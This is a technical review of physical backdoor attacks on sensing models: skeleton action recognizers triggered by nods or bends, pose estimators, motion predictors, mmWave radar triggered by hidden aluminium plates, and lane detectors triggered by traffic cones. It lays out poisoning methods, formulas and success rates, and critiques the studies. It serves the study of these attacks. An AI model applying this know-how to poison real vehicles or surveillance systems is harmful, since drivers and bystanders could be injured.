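The attacker needs recordings in which people perform an ordinary action and the trigger at the same time. Zheng and colleagues made them by editing existing recordings. They used a method from robotics that treats the body as a chain of rigid links, because shifting a few coordinates directly would stretch the bones or make the body jerk.

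For the sideways bend, the base of the spine stays where it is, and the middle of the spine leads the movement. The attacker decides where this leading joint should be at the start and end of the bend. A procedure called inverse kinematics then finds the joint angles that put it there. It starts with all angles at zero and repeats the update

$$\Theta_{n+1} = \Theta_n + \lambda\, J(\Theta_n)^{\top}\big(p_{\text{target}} - F(\Theta_n)\big)$$

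Here *F*(Θ) is the position of the leading joint when the angles are Θ, so the bracket is the remaining distance. The Jacobian matrix *J* gives the change in each coordinate for a small change in each angle. Its transpose converts the remaining distance into a correction to the angles, and λ sets the size of the step.

The frames between the start and the end get evenly spaced angles. Forward kinematics then works outwards from the base of the spine and computes a new position for every joint that the movement affects:

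$$p'_j = p'_i + R_j\,(p_j - p_i)$$

In this formula, *i* is the parent joint of *j*, *p* and *p′* are the old and new positions, and *R*ⱼ is the total rotation along the chain up to *j*. Rotation does not change the lengths of the bones. Everything beyond the leading joint turns with it as one block, so a person who salutes in the original recording still salutes in the edited one, with the arm in the same position relative to the chest.

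The sideways bend moves 16 of the 25 joints and keeps the legs still. Crossing the hands in front of the body moves 10 joints, in a separate chain for each arm. Nodding moves only the head joint, which pivots around the neck. On the *KINECAL* skeleton, a sideways bend of 20 degrees would shift the head by about 22 cm, and a nod of 20 degrees would shift it by about 5 cm.

The researchers randomly varied the duration and extent of every trigger, as well as where the hands cross. The triggers are still simpler than real movements. Their evenly spaced angles produce constant speed, whereas people speed up and slow down, and someone who leans over usually shifts their hips too.

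### Results on recorded data

Besides NTU RGB+D, the 60-class dataset mentioned earlier, the researchers used two others. NTU RGB+D 120 extends the first to 114,480 recordings in 120 classes, and PKU-MMD has almost 20,000 recordings in 51 classes. The target was "drink water" in NTU RGB+D and "bow" in PKU-MMD.

When the attackers poisoned 5% of the training recordings and gave them false labels, the attack succeeded more than 93% of the time with every combination of movement, classifier and dataset. Accuracy on clean recordings did not fall by more than 1.4 percentage points at any poisoning rate.

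The movements' success rates differed more when less of the data was poisoned. With 0.2% of NTU RGB+D poisoned, nodding worked 24% to 27% of the time, crossed hands 39% to 58%, and bending 46% to 54%. The rates sometimes rose sharply as more data was poisoned. On NTU RGB+D 120, crossed hands worked at most 11% of the time with 0.2% of the data poisoned, but at least 86% with 0.5%.

Bending on PKU-MMD stands out, with a success rate of 96% to 97% after the attackers poisoned only 0.1% of the training data, or fewer than 20 recordings. The backdoor may have little to do with this, because the target is "bow" and even a clean classifier might confuse a sideways bend with a bow. Wenger and colleagues checked for this by showing their triggers to face-recognition models without a backdoor. Zheng and colleagues report no such test, so their results don't show how much of the 96% the poisoning caused.

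False activation is another concern, since people nod and lean over all the time. NTU RGB+D provides some indirect evidence, because it has separate classes for nodding or bowing and for crossing the hands in front. If the backdoor caused every recording in one of these classes to be classified as "drink water", overall accuracy would fall by about 1.7 points. With 2% of the data poisoned, it fell by less than 0.25 points for both triggers. The correctly labeled nods in the training data may have helped the classifier distinguish a nod on its own from a nod during another action, much as extra bandanas reduced false activations in face recognition. A waiter who nods while carrying a tray would be a harder case, and the clean test data probably contains few such examples.

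### In front of a real camera

For the physical test, the researchers used a Kinect V2 to record 3,400 performances in five indoor and outdoor settings. Participants combined the three triggers with 17 ordinary actions, such as sitting down, jumping and kicking, and made some movements small and others exaggerated. The main paper does not say how many people took part. That number matters more than the number of recordings because one person's repeated bends tend to look alike.

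The table compares the digital and physical success rates for the dirty-label attack. Each range covers the three classifiers, and the percentages in the headings are shares of the whole training set.

| Trigger | Training data | Digital, 1% poisoned | Physical, 1% poisoned | Digital, 2% poisoned | Physical, 2% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodding | NTU RGB+D | 80.3–85.5% | 35.6–41.9% | 92.8–97.6% | 66.8–71.4% |
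| Nodding | NTU RGB+D 120 | 80.1–90.3% | 25.5–30.7% | 89.4–94.2% | 49.6–60.7% |
| Nodding | PKU-MMD | 64.1–78.5% | 47.8–50.1% | 98.7–99.5% | 71.0–80.2% |
| Bending sideways | NTU RGB+D | 85.7–92.5% | 69.8–81.6% | 89.9–99.2% | 88.7–91.7% |
| Bending sideways | NTU RGB+D 120 | 87.9–91.1% | 66.3–69.9% | 93.1–94.9% | 86.0–89.4% |
| Bending sideways | PKU-MMD | 99.8% | 80.2–83.0% | 99.8% | 90.8–95.1% |
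| Crossing hands | NTU RGB+D | 86.1–93.7% | 66.9–71.8% | 90.3–98.7% | 81.9–90.6% |
| Crossing hands | NTU RGB+D 120 | 94.4–97.0% | 56.6–61.6% | 97.9–99.9% | 82.8–84.8% |
| Crossing hands | PKU-MMD | 66.0–85.5% | 68.4–75.5% | 93.4–94.4% | 89.3–92.8% |

Nodding lost the most in the move to real people, probably because it moves a single joint by a few centimetres. Errors in the sensor's estimate of the head position can hide such a small change. Bending, which moves most of the upper body, lost the least.

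Doubling the poisoned share helped much more in the physical test than in the digital one. For bending with NTU RGB+D 120, it added about 3 to 7 points to the digital success rates of the three classifiers and 18 to 22 points to the physical ones. An attacker who relied on the digital results might therefore stop at 1% and succeed less often than expected in the physical attack.

Zheng and colleagues write that most models with 2% of the data poisoned had a physical success rate above 85%. By their figures, this is true of 14 of 27 combinations: all nine with bending, five of the nine with crossed hands, and none with nodding. With 1% poisoned, no combination reached 85%.

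The physical test was also easier than a real deployment because the training datasets came from Kinect V2 cameras too, so training and testing used the same kind of sensor and joint-finding software. A security camera with a pose estimator makes different errors, for example when a table hides somebody's legs, and the attack might work less well there.

No independent group appears to have repeated the physical test. Two later papers on fooling skeleton classifiers, *Bones of Contention* (2025) and *Quality-Preserving Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition* (2026), are about adversarial attacks rather than backdoors.

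### Poisoning without false labels

For the clean-label version, the attackers added the trigger only to recordings that really show the target action, so that, for example, people bend sideways while drinking.

To make the classifier rely on the bend, they also made the drinking harder to recognise. They trained a surrogate model with a different architecture from the victim's on clean data, then looked for slight changes to the joint positions that would make it misclassify the recording:

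$$\max_{\lVert\eta\rVert_2\,\le\,\varepsilon}\; L\big(f_s(T(S)+\eta),\; y_t\big)$$

Here *S* is the recording, *T* adds the trigger, η is the change to the coordinates and ε limits its total size. *L* measures how far the answer of the surrogate *f*ₛ is from the correct label *y*ₜ. The changes raised the success rate at every poisoning rate the researchers compared. At run time the attacker needs only the movement, without these changes.

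The formula limits the size of the changes but does not keep bone lengths fixed. No volunteer could produce a recording with altered bone lengths by moving in front of the camera, so the attacker has to be able to edit the skeleton files.

The poisoning rates for this attack are percentages of the target class. If all classes are the same size, the highest rate, 90%, is 1.5% of NTU RGB+D, 0.75% of NTU RGB+D 120 and about 1.8% of PKU-MMD. Poisoning 30% of one class in NTU RGB+D poisons 0.5% of the dataset, which allows a direct comparison with the dirty-label attack at 0.5%. Bending had a success rate of 60% to 65% with correct labels and 82% to 88% with false ones. Nodding had a success rate of 43% to 54% with correct labels and 51% to 69% with false ones.

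A dirty-label attacker can raise the success rate by poisoning more recordings from other classes, but a clean-label attacker can poison only the target class and soon runs out of useful recordings. On NTU RGB+D, poisoning 90% of the target class instead of 70% raised the success rate by less than three percentage points. No clean-label attack reached a success rate of 80% on any dataset, and attacks using nodding as the trigger stayed at or below 40% on NTU RGB+D 120.

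PKU-MMD is an exception to this pattern. The clean-label nod succeeded 58% to 61% of the time with about 0.6% of the dataset poisoned, while the dirty-label nod succeeded only 2% to 13% of the time with 0.5% poisoned. The paper does not explain the difference. The target may again be the reason, because a bow already includes a lowered head.

The researchers tested only the dirty-label version on real people. Clean-label success rates would probably fall in such tests too, and those for nodding were already low in the digital tests.

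### Would anyone notice the poisoned recordings?

Zheng and colleagues measured stealth by comparing the distribution of joint angles in the poisoned dataset with that in the original. One of their two measures, the earth mover's distance, is the least effort needed to turn one distribution into the other, where effort is the amount moved times the distance it moves. They did not test whether people could spot the poisoned recordings.

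This measure is bound to be small when the attacker poisons little data. Let *P* be the distribution of angles in the original recordings, *Q* the distribution in the altered ones, and ρ the share of randomly chosen recordings that the attacker alters. Only that share has to move, so

$$\text{EMD}\big((1-\rho)P + \rho Q,\; P\big) = \rho \cdot \text{EMD}(Q, P)$$

The published distances rise roughly in proportion to the share of poisoned data. For nodding, the distance was 0.011, 0.021, 0.038 and 0.087 when the attackers poisoned 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5% of the data. A low value therefore mainly reflects how few recordings were different, and is little help in judging whether any one of them would look strange to a person watching it. A dirty-label recording might look natural and still be detectable because its label is wrong. The attack also remained almost as effective against three automatic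 defences, CLP, D-BR and STRIP.

### Stickers and pose estimators

A sticker can work as a trigger when the attacker targets the pose estimator. In *Invisibility Cloak*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) poisoned several pose estimators so that a red square in the image would make a person's pose disappear from their output. The square covered 16 by 16 pixels of a 256 by 256 image, about 0.4% of its area. They poisoned 100 images, or 0.08% of COCO, a standard dataset with about 118,000 training images.

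An attacker can hide someone from an object detector by deleting the person's box from the annotations. This does not work with a typical single-person pose estimator, because it always outputs a full set of joints, even for a photograph of an empty field. The attackers therefore had to invent a false pose that other software would not recognize as a person. One option was to put all the joints at a single point. Another was to use the average output of an untampered pose estimator on landscape photographs, which worked best in most of the tests.

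For estimators that produce a probability map for each joint, they also tried setting all the maps to zero. This version was less effective than the other two. The software that reads the maps always picks the highest value, and when all the values are equal, it puts the joint in a corner of the image.

The person may not really vanish. Other software could easily overlook 17 joints stacked at a single point, but the landscape version leaves a spread-out figure with odd proportions. A self-driving car might ignore this figure or treat it as an oddly shaped pedestrian. Zhang and colleagues did not test any system that uses the poses.

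Unlike the success rates in the skeleton attack, theirs measure how closely the predicted joints match the attacker's false pose, using the same scores as for ordinary accuracy. On COCO, clean versions of the three single-person estimators scored 50.1% to 75.8% on real poses, so a score of 60% for the attack does not mean that 60% of people disappeared. The most accurate of the three was the least vulnerable relative to its ordinary score.

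All these tests were digital and used a flat square of fixed size. The experiments in *DETOUR* showed that an attack on an object detector can perform badly when its trigger moves or shrinks. Attacks on pose estimation may be less sensitive to these changes, because software often crops the image around the person first. The square worked best in the middle of the image, so a sticker on the chest would usually be in roughly the right place.

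Du et al. (2025) physically demonstrated a related attack on a gaze estimator, a model that predicts where a person is looking. When the person has a piece of white paper tape on their face, the backdoored model outputs a gaze direction chosen by the attacker. *6DAttack* (2025) describes a backdoor in models that estimate the position and orientation of objects. Its trigger is a computer-generated 3D object in the image, which shifts the estimate by a set amount.

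Visual triggers also work on classifiers that recognise actions directly from video. *Look, Listen, and Attack* (2023) includes attacks that add an image trigger to every frame, with settings that either stay the same or vary between frames. Both had high success rates on all three datasets. Some of its other triggers imitate glitches that occur naturally in video, so a viewer might see nothing suspicious. In *Temporal-Distributed Backdoor Attack Against Video Based Action Recognition*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) spread a trigger over many frames so thinly that people cannot see it, and tested it on sign language as well as everyday actions. An attacker has to edit the video file to activate this backdoor, whereas someone can activate one triggered by bending sideways without access to the system.

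### Predicting the next movement

A robot that works next to people may need to predict where they will move. *BadHMP* (Xu, Wang and Chang, 2024) planted a backdoor in two networks that make such predictions. The networks take 50 frames of a person's skeleton, or about two seconds, and predict the next 25. The trigger is a particular movement of the left arm.

To make a poisoned example, the attackers start with a source recording, for instance of someone walking. They rescale its bones to fit the person in a clean recording and replace that person's left arm with the one from the source. The other joints stay as they were. They then replace the following second with a false future, in which all the joints move as in the source recording:

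$$\tilde{p}_j(n) = \tilde{p}_j(N) + \big[p^{\text{src}}_j(n) - p^{\text{src}}_j(N)\big]$$

Here *N* is the last frame the network receives, and *n* is a later frame. The false future starts from the body's last position, so there is no visible jump. Maximum acceleration, maximum jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and average changes in bone length were close to those of the clean recordings.

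Xu and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training examples in Human3.6M, a large motion-capture dataset. They measured error as the average distance between predicted and correct joint positions. On clean recordings, one network's error for predictions one second ahead was 121.1 mm with the backdoor and 118.3 mm without it. When the trigger was present, the backdoored network's prediction was only 7.1 mm from the false motion chosen by the attacker.

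For the same triggered recordings, the network without a backdoor made predictions that were 168.5 mm from the false future. This distance is a rough measure of how far the attack shifts the prediction, and it is not much more than the normal error of 12 cm. On a second motion-capture dataset, CMU-Mocap, the two figures were further apart, at 231.5 mm and 89.8 mm. Whether a shift of this size would cause an accident depends on how much distance the robot keeps, and the study did not involve a robot.

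The attack achieved its 7.1 mm precision on an easy task, because all the poisoned examples in this experiment, in both training and testing, came from the same source recording. The network could therefore memorise one arm movement and one future. A real person could not repeat two seconds of arm movement so exactly. Zheng and colleagues varied the speed and size of their triggers for this reason, and *BadHMP* might fail on real people without similar variation.

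The backdoor still worked when the attackers poisoned less data. With 2% of Human3.6M poisoned, the prediction was 13.8 mm from the false future. Retraining the network for 30 epochs on 30% of the clean data weakened the backdoor but did not remove it, raising the distance from 7.1 mm to 21.7 mm.

Messaoud et al. applied the same idea to traffic by putting a backdoor in a model that predicts the paths of nearby vehicles, with manoeuvres such as braking as the trigger. When another vehicle brakes, the model might then predict that a car will follow a curve, even if the braking vehicle is behind that car and should not influence it.

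### Movement sensors on the body

Phones and smartwatches recognise activities using accelerometers and gyroscopes, which measure acceleration and rotation. A deliberate movement could in principle be a trigger here too, but recent studies have concentrated on altering the data. In *CLIP-guided Diffusion Model for Backdoor Generation in Sensor-based Human Activity Recognition*, Briston, Kosyk and Kuniyih (2026) planted a backdoor using the kind of generative model that produces synthetic training data for these systems. They poisoned 10% of the data, which they call "very small", although Zheng and colleagues needed only 1% or 2%.

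*Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data* (Chathoth and Lee, 2025) describes an attack on activity recognition and on systems that identify people by their gait. The attacker trains a second network to compute a small disturbance for each recording and adds it before the data reaches the recognition service. This could make a stranger's walk pass for an authorised user's. Chathoth and Lee call the attack a backdoor, but the attacker changes neither the training data nor the model, so this is an adversarial attack. It requires control over the sensor data at run time.

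## Metal reflectors on the body: radar activity recognition

A metal plate taped to someone's shirt would barely change skeleton data, which contains only joint positions, but a radar picks up the plate easily, even under clothing. In *Physical Backdoor Attacks against mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition* (IEEE International Conference on Distributed Computing Systems, 2025), Bi, Singha and colleagues used such plates to trigger a backdoor in a radar system that recognises hand gestures.

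### From echoes to heatmaps

The radar in this study operates between 76 and 81 GHz, where radio waves are just under 4 mm long. It emits chirps, which are signals whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the outgoing chirp has moved on to a higher frequency. The radar mixes the two signals, and the difference between them is a steady tone. For an object at distance *d*, as Han, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation*, explain, the frequency of this tone is

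$$f = \frac{2dS}{c}$$

where *S* is the rate at which the chirp's frequency rises and *c* is the speed of light. If the chirp rose by 100 MHz every microsecond, for example, a hand 1.5 m away would produce a tone of 1 MHz, and a hand 3 m away one of 2 MHz.

A person's hand, arm and chest all reflect at once, so the radar receives a mixture of tones. A Fourier transform separates the mixture into its frequencies, which correspond to distances. A second transform, across successive chirps, gives the speed. It uses the phase of the echo, which is very sensitive to movement. If a hand moves 1 mm toward the radar, the round trip shortens by 2 mm, or about half a wavelength. A third transform compares the echoes at different antennas to find the angle, since an echo from the left reaches the antennas on the left slightly earlier.

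The software removes background clutter and produces a heatmap with angle on one axis and distance on the other, where bright areas are strong reflections. Each gesture is a series of 32 heatmaps, or frames. During a push, the bright area from the hand moves towards the radar, and during a pull it moves away.

A convolutional network reduces each heatmap to a set of features. A second network, an LSTM, combines the 32 sets in order, and a final layer classifies the result as one of six gestures: push, pull, left swipe, right swipe, clockwise turn or anticlockwise turn.

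To train this system, three participants performed the gestures in a dormitory hallway. They stood at 12 positions, between 0.8 and 2 metres from the radar, and repeated each gesture 40 times at each position, giving 8,640 recordings. Without a backdoor, the model was 99.42% accurate, with 10 errors in 1,728 test recordings.

### Why metal shows up and cloth does not

The triggers were squares of aluminium sheet, 5 or 10 cm wide and less than a millimetre thick. Metal reflects nearly all of a radio wave, and a flat plate reflects it in one direction, like a mirror. Skin absorbs part of the wave, and the curved surface of the body scatters much of the rest. A plate that faces the radar therefore adds a strong echo at its own distance and angle. Dry cloth is thin and conducts electricity poorly, so most of the wave passes through it to a plate underneath and back.

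The change in the heatmap is still small. Bi and colleagues show heatmaps of a clockwise turn with and without a 5 cm plate, and a person would struggle to tell them apart.

They suggest that an attacker could also leave the plate somewhere in the room. This might not work as well, because the software removes echoes from the background and could also remove those from a plate that never moves.

### Choosing the frames

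The attacker in this study contributes recordings to the training data and can label them falsely, but does not control the training process. The attacker knows the design of the victim's system and trains a surrogate model of the same design.

To make a poisoned example, the attacker takes an ordinary recording of a push, replaces some of its 32 frames with frames from a push performed with the plate, and labels the whole recording "pull". Bi and colleagues replaced eight frames in their main experiments. At run time, the plate is present throughout the gesture.

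They chose the eight frames with SHAP, a method for measuring how much each part of an input contributes to a model's answer. It uses an idea from game theory, the Shapley value, which divides the winnings of a team among its members according to what each one adds. Here the frames are the team:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{Z \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|Z|!\,(M-|Z|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[f(Z \cup \{i\}) - f(Z)\big]$$

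*F* is the set of all *M* frames, and *Z* is any group of frames without frame *i*. *f*(*Z*) is the model's score for its answer when it has only the frames in *Z*, so the bracket is the change in score when frame *i* is added to that group. The fraction weights the groups so that φ is the average contribution of frame *i* over every possible order of adding the frames.

Suppose a recording had only two frames, A and B. The score for "push" is 0.2 with neither frame, 0.5 with A alone, 0.3 with B alone and 0.9 with both. Frame A adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes after B, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.45. Frame B adds 0.1 or 0.4, so its value is 0.25. The two values sum to 0.7, the whole rise from 0.2 to 0.9. With 32 frames, each frame can be added to more than two billion groups of the others, so software normally estimates the values from a sample of groups.

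Bi and colleagues computed these values for 6,912 recordings. They reasoned that a plate in the most influential frames would affect the LSTM most.

### Choosing the position

The position of the plate matters too. Bi and colleagues looked for a place on the body where it would greatly change the features that the convolutional network computes, while changing the heatmap itself as little as possible. In simplified notation, they solved

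$$\max_{p}\;\; D\big(g(H_p),\, g(H)\big) \;-\; \beta\,\lVert H_p - H \rVert$$

where *p* is the position, *H* and *H*ₚ are the heatmaps without and with the plate, *g* computes the features, and *D* is the distance between two sets of features. The weight β sets how strongly a visible change counts against a position.

Trying a real metal plate at every point on the body would take far too long, so the researchers simulated the radar echoes. Software turned videos of people making the gestures into 3D body models made of small triangles. The simulator left out the triangles hidden from the radar and added up the echoes from the rest. Each echo depends on the triangle's area, material and distance from the antennas, so the simulator can represent a plate as a patch with the reflectivity of metal. Simulating one gesture for all the radar's antennas took about 75 seconds.

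The best position for the plate varies from frame to frame because the body moves, but the plate can't be moved during a gesture. The researchers therefore chose the single point closest overall to the best positions for the separate frames, giving more weight to frames with high SHAP values.

### Results in a second room

The researchers tested the attack in a classroom rather than the hallway. The table shows the results with the 10 cm plate, an injection rate of 0.4 and eight poisoned frames per recording. All figures are approximate averages over 30 training runs. The fourth column includes every wrong answer, whether or not it was the target.

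| Gesture | Target | Attack success rate | Any wrong answer | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | Pull | over 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Left swipe | Right swipe | over 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Push | Right swipe | over 60% | 85% | over 90% |
| Push | Anticlockwise turn | over 70% | 90% | over 90% |

The attack worked best when the target was the mirror image of the gesture. A push and a pull pass through similar positions in opposite order, so many of their individual heatmaps probably look alike, and the backdoor has less evidence to override. A push looks much less like a right swipe. When the target was a right swipe, the model gave about a quarter of the recordings a label that was neither correct nor the attacker's target.

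The 5 cm plate worked about as well as the 10 cm one at getting a push labeled as a pull. Hiding the plate under clothing made little difference, as the attack succeeded 82% of the time with a hidden plate and 84% with a visible one.

Bi and colleagues also tested how much their choice of frames and plate position contributed to the attack's success. The success rate fell from 84% to 66% with the plate in a worse position, such as on the leg, and to 57% when they poisoned the first eight frames instead of the most influential ones. With both changes, it was 48%, so an attacker without a simulator or SHAP could still succeed about half the time.

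These comparisons are weaker evidence for the methods themselves. The hand may hardly have moved at the start of a recording, so almost any eight frames from the middle might work better than the first eight. The leg is also a poor place for a plate when the person is gesturing with a hand. A comparison with randomly chosen frames, or with a plate on the chest, would have been fairer.

The attack succeeded 100% of the time at all seven angles tested, from 30 degrees left to 30 degrees right, including four that were not in the training data. A few attempts failed when the researchers varied the distance. They used their best-trained model for both tests, but an attacker who only contributes data cannot choose which training run the operator will deploy, so the averages in the table are a better guide to what such an attacker could expect.

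### How much of the data was poisoned

Bi and colleagues do not define the injection rate of 0.4, but it is more likely a share of the recordings of the gesture under attack than of the whole training set. With 1,728 recordings set aside for testing, 6,912 remain for training, or about 1,152 per gesture. A rate of 0.4 across the whole training set would require about 2,765 poisoned recordings of a push, more than twice as many as there are clean ones to alter. Applied to one gesture, it would require about 460, or between 6% and 7% of the training set, whereas the skeleton attack needed only 1% or 2%.

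These 460 recordings would also have had little variety. The researchers performed each gesture with the plate nine times at each of the 12 positions, then took the poisoned frames from one of the nine recordings and used the other eight for testing. If one person did all of this, the poisoned frames for each gesture came from only 12 recordings, and the success rate is based on 96 test recordings. Averaging over 30 training runs reduces the effect of randomness in training, but it does not add people or performances.

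The change of room is also a weaker test than it appears, because the poisoned frames seem to come from the same classroom sessions as the test recordings. If so, the training data already included the second room, and the model could have learned to associate the target label with something other than the plate, such as the person or echoes off the furniture. The researchers could have checked this by recording the same person in the classroom without a plate and counting how often the backdoored model gave the target label, but they do not report such a test.

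They also don't report how a model without a backdoor responds to the plate. Reflective objects can mislead radar models that nobody has tampered with. *A Survey of Wireless Sensing Security from a Role-Based View* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes several examples, including TileMask, a passive reflector that makes radar detectors miss objects. Some of the wrong answers in the table may therefore have occurred simply because the plate or the new room confused the model. The poisoning probably accounts for much of the rest, since confusion alone would be unlikely to produce the chosen target so often, at least for the dissimilar gestures.

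The drop in clean accuracy could reveal the attack. With the left-swipe attack, accuracy was 90%, or about one error in ten, whereas the clean model made fewer than one in a hundred. If the other four gestures were unaffected, accuracy on the two swipes would average about 71%. An operator who had never trained the system without the attacker's data would have no baseline for comparison, but might still wonder why it kept confusing left and right.

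It is also unclear whether everyday metal objects would activate the backdoor by accident. Bi and colleagues do not report testing phones, keys or metal water bottles. They do mention that a metal credit card could serve as the trigger, which suggests that a card in an innocent person's wallet might activate the backdoor too. Adding correctly labeled recordings of people with such objects to the training data might make the backdoor more selective, as it did for bandanas in face recognition.

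The researchers suggest that an intruder might use the attack to evade radar surveillance. In their experiment, however, people stood within two metres of the radar and made one of six known movements, which is closer to controlling a television with hand gestures. A surveillance radar would have to handle people walking farther away and facing in any direction, and a flat plate reflects little of the signal back to the radar when it is turned away.

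### Other radio and wearable sensors

An earlier study by an overlapping team, *Securing Contrastive mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition against Adversarial Label Flipping* (Singha, Bi and colleagues, 2024), also used real radar recordings. It tested three ways of poisoning a radar system's labels on a working prototype. Label flipping lowers a model's overall accuracy and needs no trigger, so it does not give the attacker a backdoor to activate later.

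Most other recent backdoor research on radio signals has not included a physical test. *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* (2026) concerns models that identify how a radio signal encodes its data. The attacker creates the trigger by driving the transmitter's amplifier so hard that it distorts the signal. Real hardware could do this, but the results come from simulations.

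*Protocol-agnostic and Data-free Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models in RF Fingerprinting* (2025) describes an attack on a model that recognises individual radio devices by small peculiarities in their signals. The attacker supplies a pre-trained model that produces unusual internal features when given certain patterns of random noise, and the customer builds a classifier on top of it. The attacker never needs the customer's data. Zhao and Wang (2025) study data-free backdoors for activity recognition in *Data-Free Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Human Activity Recognition Models*.

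Briston and colleagues tested a backdoor attack on wearable sensors, using three public datasets of real movements. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time, but its trigger is digital, because the attacker must run the sensor data through a generative model before it reaches the classifier. Performance on clean data also fell, with the F1 score (which combines missed detections and false alarms, with a maximum of 1) dropping from 0.93 to 0.87 on one dataset.

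Chathoth and Lee report success rates of 91% to 98% for their run-time changes to movement data. One of their three datasets was easy to attack, since even random noise succeeded 67% of the time on it, compared with 7% on the gait data.

Two studies from autumn 2026 did manipulate real radio signals, although neither involves a backdoor. In *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition*, Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues (2026) altered a Wi-Fi router's signals so that other devices could not use them to work out what people nearby were doing. The method left all seven recognition models they tested doing no better than guessing, and they demonstrated it over the air with programmable radios.

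In *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes*, Kortz, Natarajkumar and colleagues (2026) placed a programmable reflector in a room with Wi-Fi sensing. The reflector is a flat board with many small elements that can each switch between two ways of reflecting a wave. The attacker first records how a real event, such as a person walking or breathing, affects the Wi-Fi signal. A neural network then helps find a sequence of reflector settings that recreates this effect when nobody is moving.

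With ordinary Wi-Fi devices, the reflector fooled three published methods for measuring breathing. In a harder test, the attacker had to estimate the victim's measurements with a separate antenna instead of accessing them directly. A classifier trained only on genuine recordings still identified the activity as the one the attacker intended 58% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

This is a form of sensor spoofing, so the attacker needs no access to training but must install the electronic reflector near the victim's devices and calibrate it. An aluminium plate costs a few dollars and needs no power or calibration during the attack, but it works only if someone has already poisoned the training data.

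## Traffic cones and mud: lane detection in vehicles

An attacker targeting a gesture recogniser only has to choose which wrong answer it should give from a short list. A lane detector instead outputs the shape of each lane line in a picture from a car's front camera, and other software uses those lines to steer. To make the car leave its lane, an attacker has to move or bend the detected lines.

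### What a lane detector outputs

TuSimple is a public collection of motorway pictures, with 3,626 for training and 2,782 for testing, each 1,280 by 720 pixels. Each lane line is annotated as a series of points, one for each of a set of fixed heights in the image.

Detectors find these points in several ways. Segmentation models classify each pixel as part of a line or not. Row-wise models select the most likely position in each row, and anchor-based models adjust a set of candidate lines. Polynomial models output the coefficients of a curve. The usual accuracy score is the share of points within 20 pixels of the correct position.

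A car mainly needs the two lines on either side of it to stay in its lane, but the usual score weights every line in the picture equally. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021) makes this criticism and adds that the 20-pixel limit has no justification. Both problems affect the backdoor results below.

### Two cones and a false bend

*Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes the first backdoor planted in lane detectors. The trigger is a pair of traffic cones in the neighbouring lane, close to the line, one upright and one on its side. The researchers searched common driving datasets and found no such pair. The attacker is a company that supplies or annotates images and does not know what type of detector the customer will train.

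In the dirty-label version, the researchers pasted the cones into ordinary pictures and redrew the nearby lane line so that it veered in the wrong direction. They altered 20 to 100 training pictures, or 0.6% to 2.8% of the total, and trained one detector of each type.

They measured the effect as a change of direction. Let *P*ₛ be the car's position, *P*g the midpoint between the far ends of the two correct lines, and *P*ₜ the same midpoint for the predicted lines. The rotation angle is

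$$\alpha = \arccos\frac{\overrightarrow{P_sP_g}\cdot\overrightarrow{P_sP_t}}{\lVert\overrightarrow{P_sP_g}\rVert\;\lVert\overrightarrow{P_sP_t}\rVert}$$

With 100 poisoned pictures, the average angle on 50 test pictures with cones was between 20.8° and 25.4°, depending on the detector. Detectors without a backdoor had average angles of only 0.8° to 3.1° on pictures with cones, so the cones alone caused little error. Without cones, the backdoored detectors were about as accurate as the clean ones.

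Han and colleagues state in their introduction that the attack succeeds about 96% of the time with less than 3% of the data poisoned. That figure does not appear in their detailed results, and in their appendix they call the success rate "very low" when calculated with a conventional formula. They explain that the formula includes every line in the picture, while the attack affects only the car's own lane. On one detector, for example, accuracy was 94.4% without the cones and still 70.5% with them.

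The angles are better evidence, but an average of 25° could come from a turn of 25° in every picture, or from a turn of 50° in half of them and none in the rest. The researchers also appear to measure the angle in the image, where perspective compresses the distant road into a few rows of pixels, so it does not correspond directly to a steering angle.

### Correct annotations on the wrong picture

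For the clean-label version, Han and colleagues used the weakness in image shrinking that *TransCAB* also exploits. They took one photograph of a road bending right, *s*₀, and another of a road bending left, and added the cones to the second to make *s*₁. They then looked for an altered picture *s*\* that would resemble the first at full size and the second after shrinking:

$$\min_{s^*}\;\; \lVert s^* - s_0\rVert_2 + \lVert \text{scale}(s^*) - s_1\rVert_2$$

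The altered picture keeps the annotation for the right-hand bend, which looks correct to anyone who checks it at full size. But the detector trains on the shrunken picture, which shows a left-hand bend with cones beside the road. It therefore learns to output a right-hand bend for a left-hand one with cones. The attack also works in the other direction. Average angles with the cones were 21.3° to 34.9° for detectors with the backdoor and 0.7° to 4.3° for those without it.

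As with *TransCAB*, the attacker must know the shrinking method and the input size. Of 21 open-source lane detectors the researchers checked, 20 used one of four common shrinking functions, so an attacker could prepare poisoned pictures for each function. But the four detectors in the study had input sizes ranging from 320 by 180 to 800 by 288 pixels, so an attacker who knew nothing about the victim's detector would have to cover many combinations of function and size.

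Han and colleagues tested the backdoor on a small unmanned ground vehicle and a Baidu Apollo development car, in a car park and on an ordinary road. With the cones in place, the ground vehicle's detector mistook a right-hand bend for a left-hand one, and the vehicle turned left and hit roadside trees. The researchers do not describe the Apollo car making a similar turn or report how many runs they made with either vehicle.

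### Why the cones stop working

The upright cone hides the fallen one from some positions on the road, and both cones move across the image as the car approaches. If the cones were always in the same place in the poisoned images, the detector may respond only when they appear there, as happened with the fixed patch in *DETOUR*.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, recreated the cone attack in digital tests. They kept the cones in a fixed place and trained detectors to shift every lane line sideways by 60 pixels. They defined the attack success rate as the share of lane points within 20 pixels of the attacker's false position. On the anchor-based detector LaneATT, this rate was 94% with the cones in their original place, 64% from a different viewpoint and 55% when the cones moved. Simulated sunlight reduced it to 51%.

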